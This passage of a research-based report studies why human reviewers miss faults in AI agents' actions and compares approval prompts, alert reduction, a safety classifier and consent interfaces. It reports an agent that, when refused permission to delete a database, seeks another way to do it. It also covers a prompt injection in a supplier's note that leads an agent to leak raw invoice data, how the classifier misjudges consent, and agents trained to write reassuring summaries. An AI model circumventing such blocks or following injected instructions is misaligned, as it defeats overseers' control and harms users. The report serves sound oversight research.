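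One explanation, which resembles the probability matching people show with unreliable alarms, is that watchers begin by overestimating how often signals occur and report fewer as they learn the real rate. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. If it is right, some of the decrement is an adjustment to a low base rate rather than tiredness. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement with a half-hour break or a telephone call, neither of which gave watchers any information about how often the hand took a double step. Telling people how they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay close attention did not.

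The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch, applies most directly to a reviewer who watches agents live. Accuracy also falls as events come faster, even when the share that are signals stays the same, so a combined log of several agents is likely to be harder to watch than one log. Reading a log afterwards is different because the signal in Mackworth's clock test, a double step of the hand, was over in a moment, whereas a log entry stays on the screen and the reviewer sets the pace.

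A steady detection rate doesn't prove that people are monitoring well. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in 100 did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures where they had found nothing.

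Baddeley and Colquhoun found something similar in 1969, according to the 2025 review. Their subjects saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report whether one was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were common, people found more of them but also reported more that weren't there, as they would if they needed less evidence to say yes.

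Requiring more evidence for something rare is reasonable, and signal detection theory can show how much it costs. Suppose a reviewer reads every entry in a log and questions those that look wrong. Write *b* for the base rate, as before, and *k* for how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer questions an entry. If *k* is 10, the evidence must be ten times as likely to come from a faulty entry as from a sound one. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a missed fault and a needless question as equally bad, should set

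*k* = (1 − *b*) / *b*.

In the standard form of the theory, where the evidence from sound and faulty entries follows two bell curves of the same width, the catch rate is then

Φ(*d′*/2 − ln *k* / *d′*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Replacing *d′*/2 with −*d′*/2 gives the share of sound entries that the reviewer questions needlessly.

The table compares three situations for a reviewer with a *d′* of 3, about what students scored when reading the gauge without an aid.

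| Base rate | What the reviewer tries to do | Catch rate | Sound entries questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Make as few mistakes as possible | 93% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | Make as few mistakes as possible | 21% | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | Lose as little time as possible | 79% | 1.4% |

The reviewer in the second row can tell faults from sound entries just as well as the one in the first, but misses almost four in five faults. With 10 faults among 10,000 entries, most weak signs of trouble are harmless, so dismissing them keeps the total number of mistakes low.

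The third row uses the figures from the earlier example, which make an entry worth checking if its chance of being faulty exceeds one in 120. That lowers *k* from 999 to about 8. The reviewer catches 79% of the faults but also questions about 136 sound entries a day, which takes more than 11 hours at five minutes each. Telling reviewers to be accurate could therefore do harm if they take it to mean being right about as many entries as possible.

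Real reviewers don't calculate *k*, and the bell curves are a simplification. The formula also leaves out reviewers' tendency to stop searching early, which would lower the catch rate further. Still, the formula helps explain why a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee. As faults become rarer, a reviewer who adapts to the new base rate will catch a smaller share of the remaining faults.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals went on to do better than those who practised with rare ones, whatever the later signal rate. This is one reason to expect that the faults organisations plant to measure the catch rate also affect it.

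### Complacency towards reliable automation

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for, because it has worked well so far. Checking less can also be sensible, as it was for the reviewer who skipped the unflagged entries in the 10,000-entry example.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and treated complacency as a matter of where people direct their attention, one that arises mainly when other tasks compete for that attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment in 1993 in which volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when its reliability kept changing.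 They had no such trouble catching failures when the gauges were their only task.

Using an agent encourages people to take on other tasks, since freeing up time is much of the reason to use one. Most of the people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to do other things while its agent worked. *Looks Fine to Me* reports similar accounts from interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One participant examined the system's work at first but stopped once it was "doing a good job". Another described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent ran. Several said they still checked work that mattered, which would be sensible if they judged the stakes correctly.

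Seeing an agent fail can restore people's attention, perhaps only briefly. In the paper's main experiment, participants who had just seen the agent fail visibly caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task. If the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The drop is consistent with complacency, with a single success enough to restore trust. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Across all tasks, participants caught 39% of hidden faults before seeing a visible failure and 40% after.

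### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of approval prompts so far comes from Anthropic, whose software-writing agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic paid through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied.

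Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that decides in its "auto mode" whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

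Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People were a poor backup for the classifier. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

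Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, these two figures describe different people. Testers who had reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster or had tasks that produced more prompts. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group, so it is hard to tell how precise the 5% is.

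Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so repetition during the session can't explain most of the failure. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from earlier work, cared little about a test environment that wasn't theirs, or failed to recognise the command as dangerous. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but does not print them, and it reports no test in which people knew to look for one.

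Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in an announcement that the classifier would replace most approval prompts by default. A classifier can also reach a high catch rate by blocking too many harmless commands. Anthropic does not report how many this one blocked in the experiment, so the 89% alone does not show how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones. These limitations do not explain the testers' 13.6%, and in a study this large, chance alone is unlikely to have moved that figure by more than about two percentage points. But the figure may not apply to developers working on their own code, who have more to lose and know better what a command would do.

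Anthropic also found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. The company thinks this suggests many users click without reading. But careful users might approve just as many, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve everything the agent proposes. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, look different and concern something the user cares about, and any of these differences could keep attention high. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they have little reason to refuse a safe command. The gap between the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts and the 39% rate for plans therefore can't measure how much less carefully people read the prompts.

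Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users decided in advance that the prompts weren't worth the interruption, rather than missing them through inattention.

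### Looking carefully and still missing the fault

An attentive reviewer can still miss a fault. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent fault in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

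Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was barely higher when they had caught the fault, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three.

The hardest fault to catch was in a program that merged overlapping class times. It also merged classes that did not overlap if one started exactly when the other ended. One of twelve participants caught this, but the group's average confidence was 4.08. Another program, which added up customers' bills, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of twelve caught that. A single test with a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, exposed the fault, but rerunning the supplied example did not.

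The researchers traced how far each participant got with each silent fault. The 43 unsolved cases ended as follows:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault and misread it | 5 |
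| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant made some further effort to check the code. Asking the agent to check its own work may have reassured participants without giving them much information. Beginners caught 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

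Time spent was a better sign than confidence that a participant had caught the fault. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the fault (4.14 versus 3.49). Supervisors might therefore learn more by asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked an item than by asking how sure they are, as long as they compare each reviewer's answers only with that reviewer's other answers. People use such scales differently, and participants who generally rated themselves highly were no more thorough than the rest.

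After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%, while confidence hardly changed. Participants did not run extra checks more often, but they recognised more of the faults. Practice may have contributed to the improvement along with the feedback.

The exercises were short, the researchers had inserted the faults, and most participants were not advanced programmers, so the 39% is not an estimate of the catch rate in a software company. It also doesn't mean that these participants were more attentive than Anthropic's testers, because they worked on each program for several minutes, while the testers had to judge a single command in passing.

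### Which causes the experiments separate

An experiment can isolate a cause only if it varies that cause and holds the others constant. Few of the experiments above do this fully, and those that most resemble agent oversight do it least.

| Experiment | What varied | What it isolates | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Whether warnings changed in appearance | Habituation | Other reasons for the decline in both groups |
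| Consent dialogs | Wording and resemblance to a licence agreement | The effect of a familiar appearance | How people acquired the habit |
| Clock test | Time on watch and breaks | The vigilance decrement | Lapses, sensitivity and a stricter criterion |
| Luggage-like pictures | How often a tool appeared | The low-prevalence effect | A stricter criterion and stopping early |
| Engine gauges | Whether reliability stayed constant | Complacency | How far it applies to agents |
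| 1,053 testers | How many prompts came before the dangerous one | None of the four | All four, and skill |
| 36 programmers | Whether the fault was visible | The effect of a visible failure | Attention and skill |

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits four explanations equally well. After 50 prompts, a tester could have become habituated to seeing the same kind of box. The tester had also been working longer, which could have caused a vigilance decrement. All 50 commands had presumably been harmless, so by Laplace's rule the tester's estimate of the chance that the next one was dangerous would have fallen to one in 52, compared with one in seven after five prompts. Those harmless commands would also have given the tester more reason to trust the agent.

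*Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to ruling out some causes of missed faults. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, so faults were not rare, and six tasks left little time for habituation. Complacency may explain some of the missed faults, but it doesn't explain why a participant would run a test, see the wrong answer and take it for the right one.

Anthropic's researchers could separate the causes by randomly assigning testers to versions that differed in one respect. They could measure habituation by changing the look of the prompts, and the effect of time by spreading the same number of prompts over a longer session. Including several dangerous commands early on would show how much rarity matters, but would also reduce trust in the agent. The most useful addition would be a group of testers told that one command was dangerous and asked to find it. If most of them also missed it, better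 attention would not have helped the other 1,053 testers much.

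## Removing, grouping and combining alerts before display

Refineries and chemical plants had too many alarms long before people oversaw AI agents. On older control panels, every alarm needed its own light and wiring, which kept the number down. Digital control systems made alarms easy to add, and engineers added many. Alarm management developed in response. Before alarms reach the screen, engineers remove those that nobody can act on, silence those that don't matter at the moment, and merge those that share a cause.

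### Alarm floods and rate limits

An explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

What engineers call an alarm flood begins when more than 10 new alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when a ten-minute period brings fewer than five, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. In poorly performing systems, peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common, which is more than one every 2.4 seconds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

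Most of the limits that plants use come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. EEMUA 191 has no mandatory requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it (Institution of Chemical Engineers [IChemE], 2021). The figures below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on both documents. It used the third edition of EEMUA 191, and a fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since appeared.

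| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | Under 5 | More than 20 |

The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant respond. According to Chemical Engineering, the limits are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust them.

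By these limits, a reviewer who gets 109 alerts in a six-hour day, about three every ten minutes, has a poor alarm system. The ten-minute figure doesn't carry over to someone reading a log, who doesn't have to wait for a tank to cool, but a limit for reviewers can be derived in the same way. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can handle at most two alerts every ten minutes, with no time left for anything else. The average can also be acceptable when the worst moments are not. Thirty-six alerts would be on target if they were spread evenly over six hours, but they would be a flood if they all arrived in ten minutes.

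### Deciding which alarms to keep

According to HSE, every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Many approval prompts would fail this test. In the invoice log, "Send 23 emails?" gives the reviewer nothing to do but say yes or no. It would be better to ask the reviewer whether one particular address belongs to Hartley & Sons. A notice that the agent has read a file needs no response, so it belongs in the log rather than among the alerts.

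Plants apply the test in a review called rationalisation. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that a facilitator lead a team of specialists through it, and that the team use the operators' views as part of the evidence. The team follows a written policy that defines what counts as an alarm and how to assign priorities. Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so an existing plant can usually begin with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. If the plant still misses its targets after dealing with those, the team reviews the whole list.

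A few sources can produce much of the alert load. In the San Francisco intensive-care study, one patient accounted for 45% of the judged alarms.

An alarm that is useful only some of the time can be suppressed instead of removed. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time and then restores it automatically. If an alarm flickers on and off, engineers can add a short delay before it sounds, or a deadband, which keeps it from clearing until the reading is well within the limit again. Another common fault is that one problem sets off separate alarms for its cause and each of its effects, all with similar priority. These alarms can be merged.

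Each of these changes can also hide real problems. In the intensive-care data, excluding the patient with the implanted device, only 12 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia lasted 30 seconds. A 30-second delay would have silenced the other 156 and delayed the warning of 12 life-threatening episodes by half a minute each. Patients would benefit only if nurses, hearing far fewer alarms, responded to the remaining ones more than 30 seconds faster than they do now, which the alarm counts can't show.

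The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing a change before making it, by replaying the past month or year of alarms as if the change had already been in place. Agent logs suit this well because the records already exist, but the replay has to cover a long enough period. By the earlier calculation, an alert is worth opening if the chance that it is real exceeds one in 120, so a rule that fires twice a day and is right once in 100 times is just worth keeping. A month's replay would cover 60 of its alerts, with a 55% chance that none were real, in which case the team would probably delete the rule. In a year's replay, with 730 alerts, the chance of seeing no real one is less than one in 1,000.

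Alarms can also be part of a plant's safety case, the argument that its risks are under control. If a hazard study assumes that an operator will respond to a certain alarm, removing the alarm removes a safeguard, and the Safety Centre asks for any such change to be fed back into the study. A firm that tells its customers or regulators that a person approves every payment would need to do the same kind of review before removing the approval prompt.

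### Grouping repeats into one incident

Grouping keeps every alert but shows related ones as a single item. The simplest method groups alerts by source and rule, so all alerts that the same rule raises about the same agent appear as one incident with a count.

In the 10,000-entry example, the detector raises 109 alerts a day, of which 100 are false. Suppose all 100 come from a rule that flags emails to unfamiliar addresses, and that one agent set it off 100 times by writing to new customers. Grouping these alerts into one incident leaves the reviewer with ten items to open instead of 109. At five minutes each, checking them takes 50 minutes a day instead of about nine hours. Nine of the ten items are real, so the reviewer has good reason to take each one seriously.

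Now suppose that one of the nine real faults is an email that the same agent sent to the wrong customer, whose address was also unfamiliar. The rule flags it, and it becomes one of 101 alerts in the group. A reviewer who opens one at random and finds a harmless greeting will probably close the incident. The chance of picking the faulty email is about 1%, so the reviewer is almost as likely to miss it as if the rule had not flagged it. For an even chance of finding it, the reviewer would have to open half the group.

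Splitting the group more finely can make the fault visible again. If the software also grouped alerts by whether the address matches the customer's record, the alert with the wrong address would appear on its own. But splitting by the address itself would turn the group back into 101 separate alerts. Deciding which differences should split a group requires some idea of what a fault will look like.

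Grouping works best when the alerts share a cause, like the 1,069 that one compromised server set off at the Illinois supercomputing centre. Source and rule are only a rough guide to cause, and grouping by them can also separate alerts that belong together. If 20 agents use the same faulty template, for example, the reviewer gets 20 incidents for one mistake.

When an incident stays open for weeks, a real fault on Thursday can join a group that the reviewer dismissed on Monday and go unnoticed. Shelved alarms come back after a set time for much the same reason. A grouped incident could also reappear after a few days, or sooner if its count jumped or it gained an alert unlike the others.

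### Replacing approval prompts with a classifier

Approval prompts are harder to reduce than alerts because the agent stops and waits for each one. Claude Code's auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, the company said it would extend the mode to most Claude apps on those plans.

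Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the classifier. Searching and reading files can't change anything, so the agent may do both freely. It may also edit files inside the project, where the user can inspect the edits later through version control. The user's narrow rules still apply, such as one that allows a code formatter to run. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. Other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

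The classifier works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes or no, and blocks borderline actions. If it blocks an action, a slower check reasons about the same material before deciding. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%.

The second check also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The fast check missed 6.6% of them and the full classifier missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

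In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a set of proposed code changes, and has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something, and so that hostile text in a web page could not reach it. Without them, however, the classifier can miss mistakes. In the invoice log, it would see a search for "Hartley" and then 23 emails of the kind the user had requested, but not the search result listing two firms, so it would probably allow the emails.

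When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, or stops if there is no user to ask. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 mistaken blocks, if those blocks were randomly scattered. They may well cluster, because an agent that needs one particular action to finish its task can have it blocked three times in a row.

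The biggest change is that the agent, rather than a person, deals with false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones. About five out of six blocks would then be mistaken (a precision of about 17%). A person who received these blocks as alerts would soon learn to dismiss them, whereas the agent only has to try something else.

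Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be worse than manual review for someone who carefully reads every prompt. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review routine prompts well enough to do better than the classifier.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

That experiment took place in an artificial environment, so Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

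Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety software may flag sessions in one mode more often than in the other. The invented figures below show how much that could matter. In this example, both modes cause the same amount of harm and the software flags every harmful session, but it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode.

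| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 937 | 2,562 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The software might do this if, for instance, it treated a blocked command as a reason to check a session, but there is no evidence that it did. If it flagged harmless sessions more often under manual approval, the real advantage of auto mode would be larger than reported.

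Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who switched it on may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for work they considered risky. But auto mode also lets the agent run for longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it graded, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap could be due to chance. A model's grades can also be wrong in ways that favour one mode. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support. Randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other, and grading a random sample of their sessions, would give much better evidence.

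### Combining the facts into one consequence

Some prompts have to remain, and a person can judge them only with the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer connects them with earlier steps. In its leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who reads only the request has no reason to refuse.

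The proposed remedy is an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A recorder tracks which files came from which sources, without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent writes a new file after reading three others, the new file inherits the history of all three. When the agent asks for approval, the interface shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action, and one statement that combines the relevant history. In the example, the reviewer sees that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement, but must still decide whether the action breaks the instruction.

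Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other interfaces. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, assigned 20 to each interface, and gave each person 12 requests to approve or refuse. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Across the 960 decisions, the results were:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
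|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Prompt with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The same, with the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log. The log and the ledger contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of combining those facts. The difference was 10 unsafe approvals out of 120. After adjustment for the scenarios and other factors, the estimated reduction with the ledger was 7.9 points (95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). The ledger probably helped, but the study is too small to rule out no effect.

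The evidence that the ledger saved time is a little stronger. Decisions took about five seconds less with it than with the log, and the interval for that difference (0.1 to 11 seconds) just excludes zero. Both were slower than the plain prompt. For the reviewer with 40 prompts a day, the ledger would take 22 minutes instead of the plain prompt's 11, which is manageable. Several hundred prompts a day would take too long, so this kind of display depends on removing most of the prompts first.

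The ledger made no difference for violations that ran through several intermediate steps; people approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may compress such a chain too much and that reviewers may need to see it step by step.

Volunteers using the ledger also refused about 14% of the legitimate requests. That might be tolerable when half of all requests are malicious. If only one in 1,000 were malicious, refusing one in seven legitimate requests would make the agent almost useless, and reviewers would presumably become more lenient. The low-prevalence effect suggests they would then also miss more of the malicious requests. The study's analysis was not planned in advance, and nobody has tested the ledger where violations are rare.

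Every combined statement in the user study was accurate, but in real use, software has to find the connection first. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring software behind the ledger raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations (89%) and for 5 of 120 harmless actions. It detected 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the request itself and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's instruction, leaving only general warnings that an action was "sensitive", the software detected only 30 of those 80 and its false alarms tripled.

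Five false alarms in 120 is a rate of about 4%. If one action in 1,000 were a violation, only about 2% of alerts would point to real violations. The test reused 24 scenarios five times each, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that the monitor alone would not solve the cry-wolf problem. Besides "allowed" and "violation", the monitor can give a useful third answer, that the records are incomplete. Hossain and colleagues propose sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing. When their tests blocked those cases automatically, agents with part of the record missing finished only 77% of their legitimate tasks.

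### How much to send to a person

If reviewing tires people, each request sent to them makes the next one a little less safe. Turan (2026) modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk and a language model scored the rest. In the simulation, every action at or above a chosen score went to a human reviewer.

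The simulated reviewer is perfect at first and gets worse after a certain number of reviews. Write *n* for the number of reviews so far and *K* for the reviewer's capacity. The chance of catching a dangerous action is the larger of 0.2 and

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *K*)

once *n* exceeds *K*. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and reaches the floor of 20% after 65.

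| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, a reviewer who sees every request lets more dangerous actions through than one who sees about two-thirds of them. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to data from real people, so the best shares in the table don't show how many requests a firm should send to a reviewer. Those shares also depend on a test set in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous.

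The model is more useful for showing that the decision to send a routine request to a person depends heavily on how much each extra review lowers later performance, which researchers have not measured for agent oversight. Suppose a reviewer has just reached capacity and 20 dangerous actions are still to come, all while performance is falling. If one extra review lowers the chance of catching each of them by 0.02, it causes 0.4 additional misses on average, so it is worthwhile only if the action under review has more than a 40% chance of being dangerous. If it lowered that chance by 0.001 instead, the threshold would be 2%.

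The existing evidence doesn't closely match Turan's curve. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a fresh reviewer can be far from perfect. The simulated reviewer never recovers, but a half-hour break restored people's performance in the clock experiments. A real curve might start lower, fall less steeply and reset every morning.

Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. These reviewers were simulated, but a firm's staff could easily differ as much. If they did, no single setting would remove only the requests that everybody considers pointless.

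### The dispute over routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies should stop relying on people to approve agents' actions one by one. He told The Register that reviewers start out doing a good job, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared them with a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency.

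Amazon instead limits what agents can do and holds people responsible for the result. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. If a script that an agent wrote causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine also found that an agent refused permission to delete a database without explanation will look for another way to delete it, and that explaining the reason works much better.

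Mitchell and colleagues share much of the diagnosis but want to keep people mentally involved. They argue that using automation weakens the skills needed for oversight, so a person who has let agents do the work for months will be least able to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include having agents finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, giving people breaks and rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly practise the job without AI. They also favour some deliberate friction, such as asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's.

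Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent acts, while a search engine only returns results for someone to judge. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that any interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. They also warn that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that discourage checking.

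The two sides are closer than "remove the human" and "keep the human" suggest. Mitchell and colleagues would let an agent act alone within set limits, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and save people's attention for decisions that do. Amazon's permission limits would fit that description. Both sides would probably remove most of the 40 harmless prompts a day.

They disagree about what should happen to the few decisions that are left. Accountability gives whoever deploys an agent a reason to set its permissions carefully, but it mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. Hartley Ltd would still have received the email, and the log would accurately record on whose behalf the agent had sent it. When an action is irreversible and fixed rules can't distinguish a right address from a wrong one, a person or a system has to check it beforehand.

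Mitchell and colleagues have the better answer for those cases in principle, but little evidence yet that their measures work on agent oversight. They draw mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and they acknowledge early signs that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Brandwine's evidence is Amazon's experience, as he described it to a reporter, and Amazon sells the cloud services on which many agents run. The experiments so far support his view of routine approval. A person who clicks through hundreds of safe requests adds little protection, and removing those requests does little harm as long as something else checks the dangerous ones.

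## Ranking log entries by need for review

After a firm has removed, merged or blocked what it can, the reviewer may still have more items than they have time to check. In the 10,000-entry example, one person could check only 72 of the day's 109 alerts. A reviewer who works through them in time order will miss the faults from late in the day. A ranked list puts the entries that most need review at the top.

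Ranking also keeps every entry, so users may accept it more readily than suppression. In a 1998 study of petrochemical plants for HSE, Bransby and Jenkinson found that many users would rather get an extra nuisance alarm than have software wrongly silence an alarm (recounted in *Heed*, Albrecht-Buehler's 2008 doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University).

### From estimate to screen

An attention-weighted display uses position, size or colour to show a software estimate of how much each item needs review. The software updates its estimates and the display whenever a new event arrives.

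In the invoice log, entry 3 would get a moderate estimate because one address was missing. Entry 4, where the agent took the first of two matches, would get a higher one. That estimate would peak just before entry 6, when the emails are about to go out, and fall afterwards.

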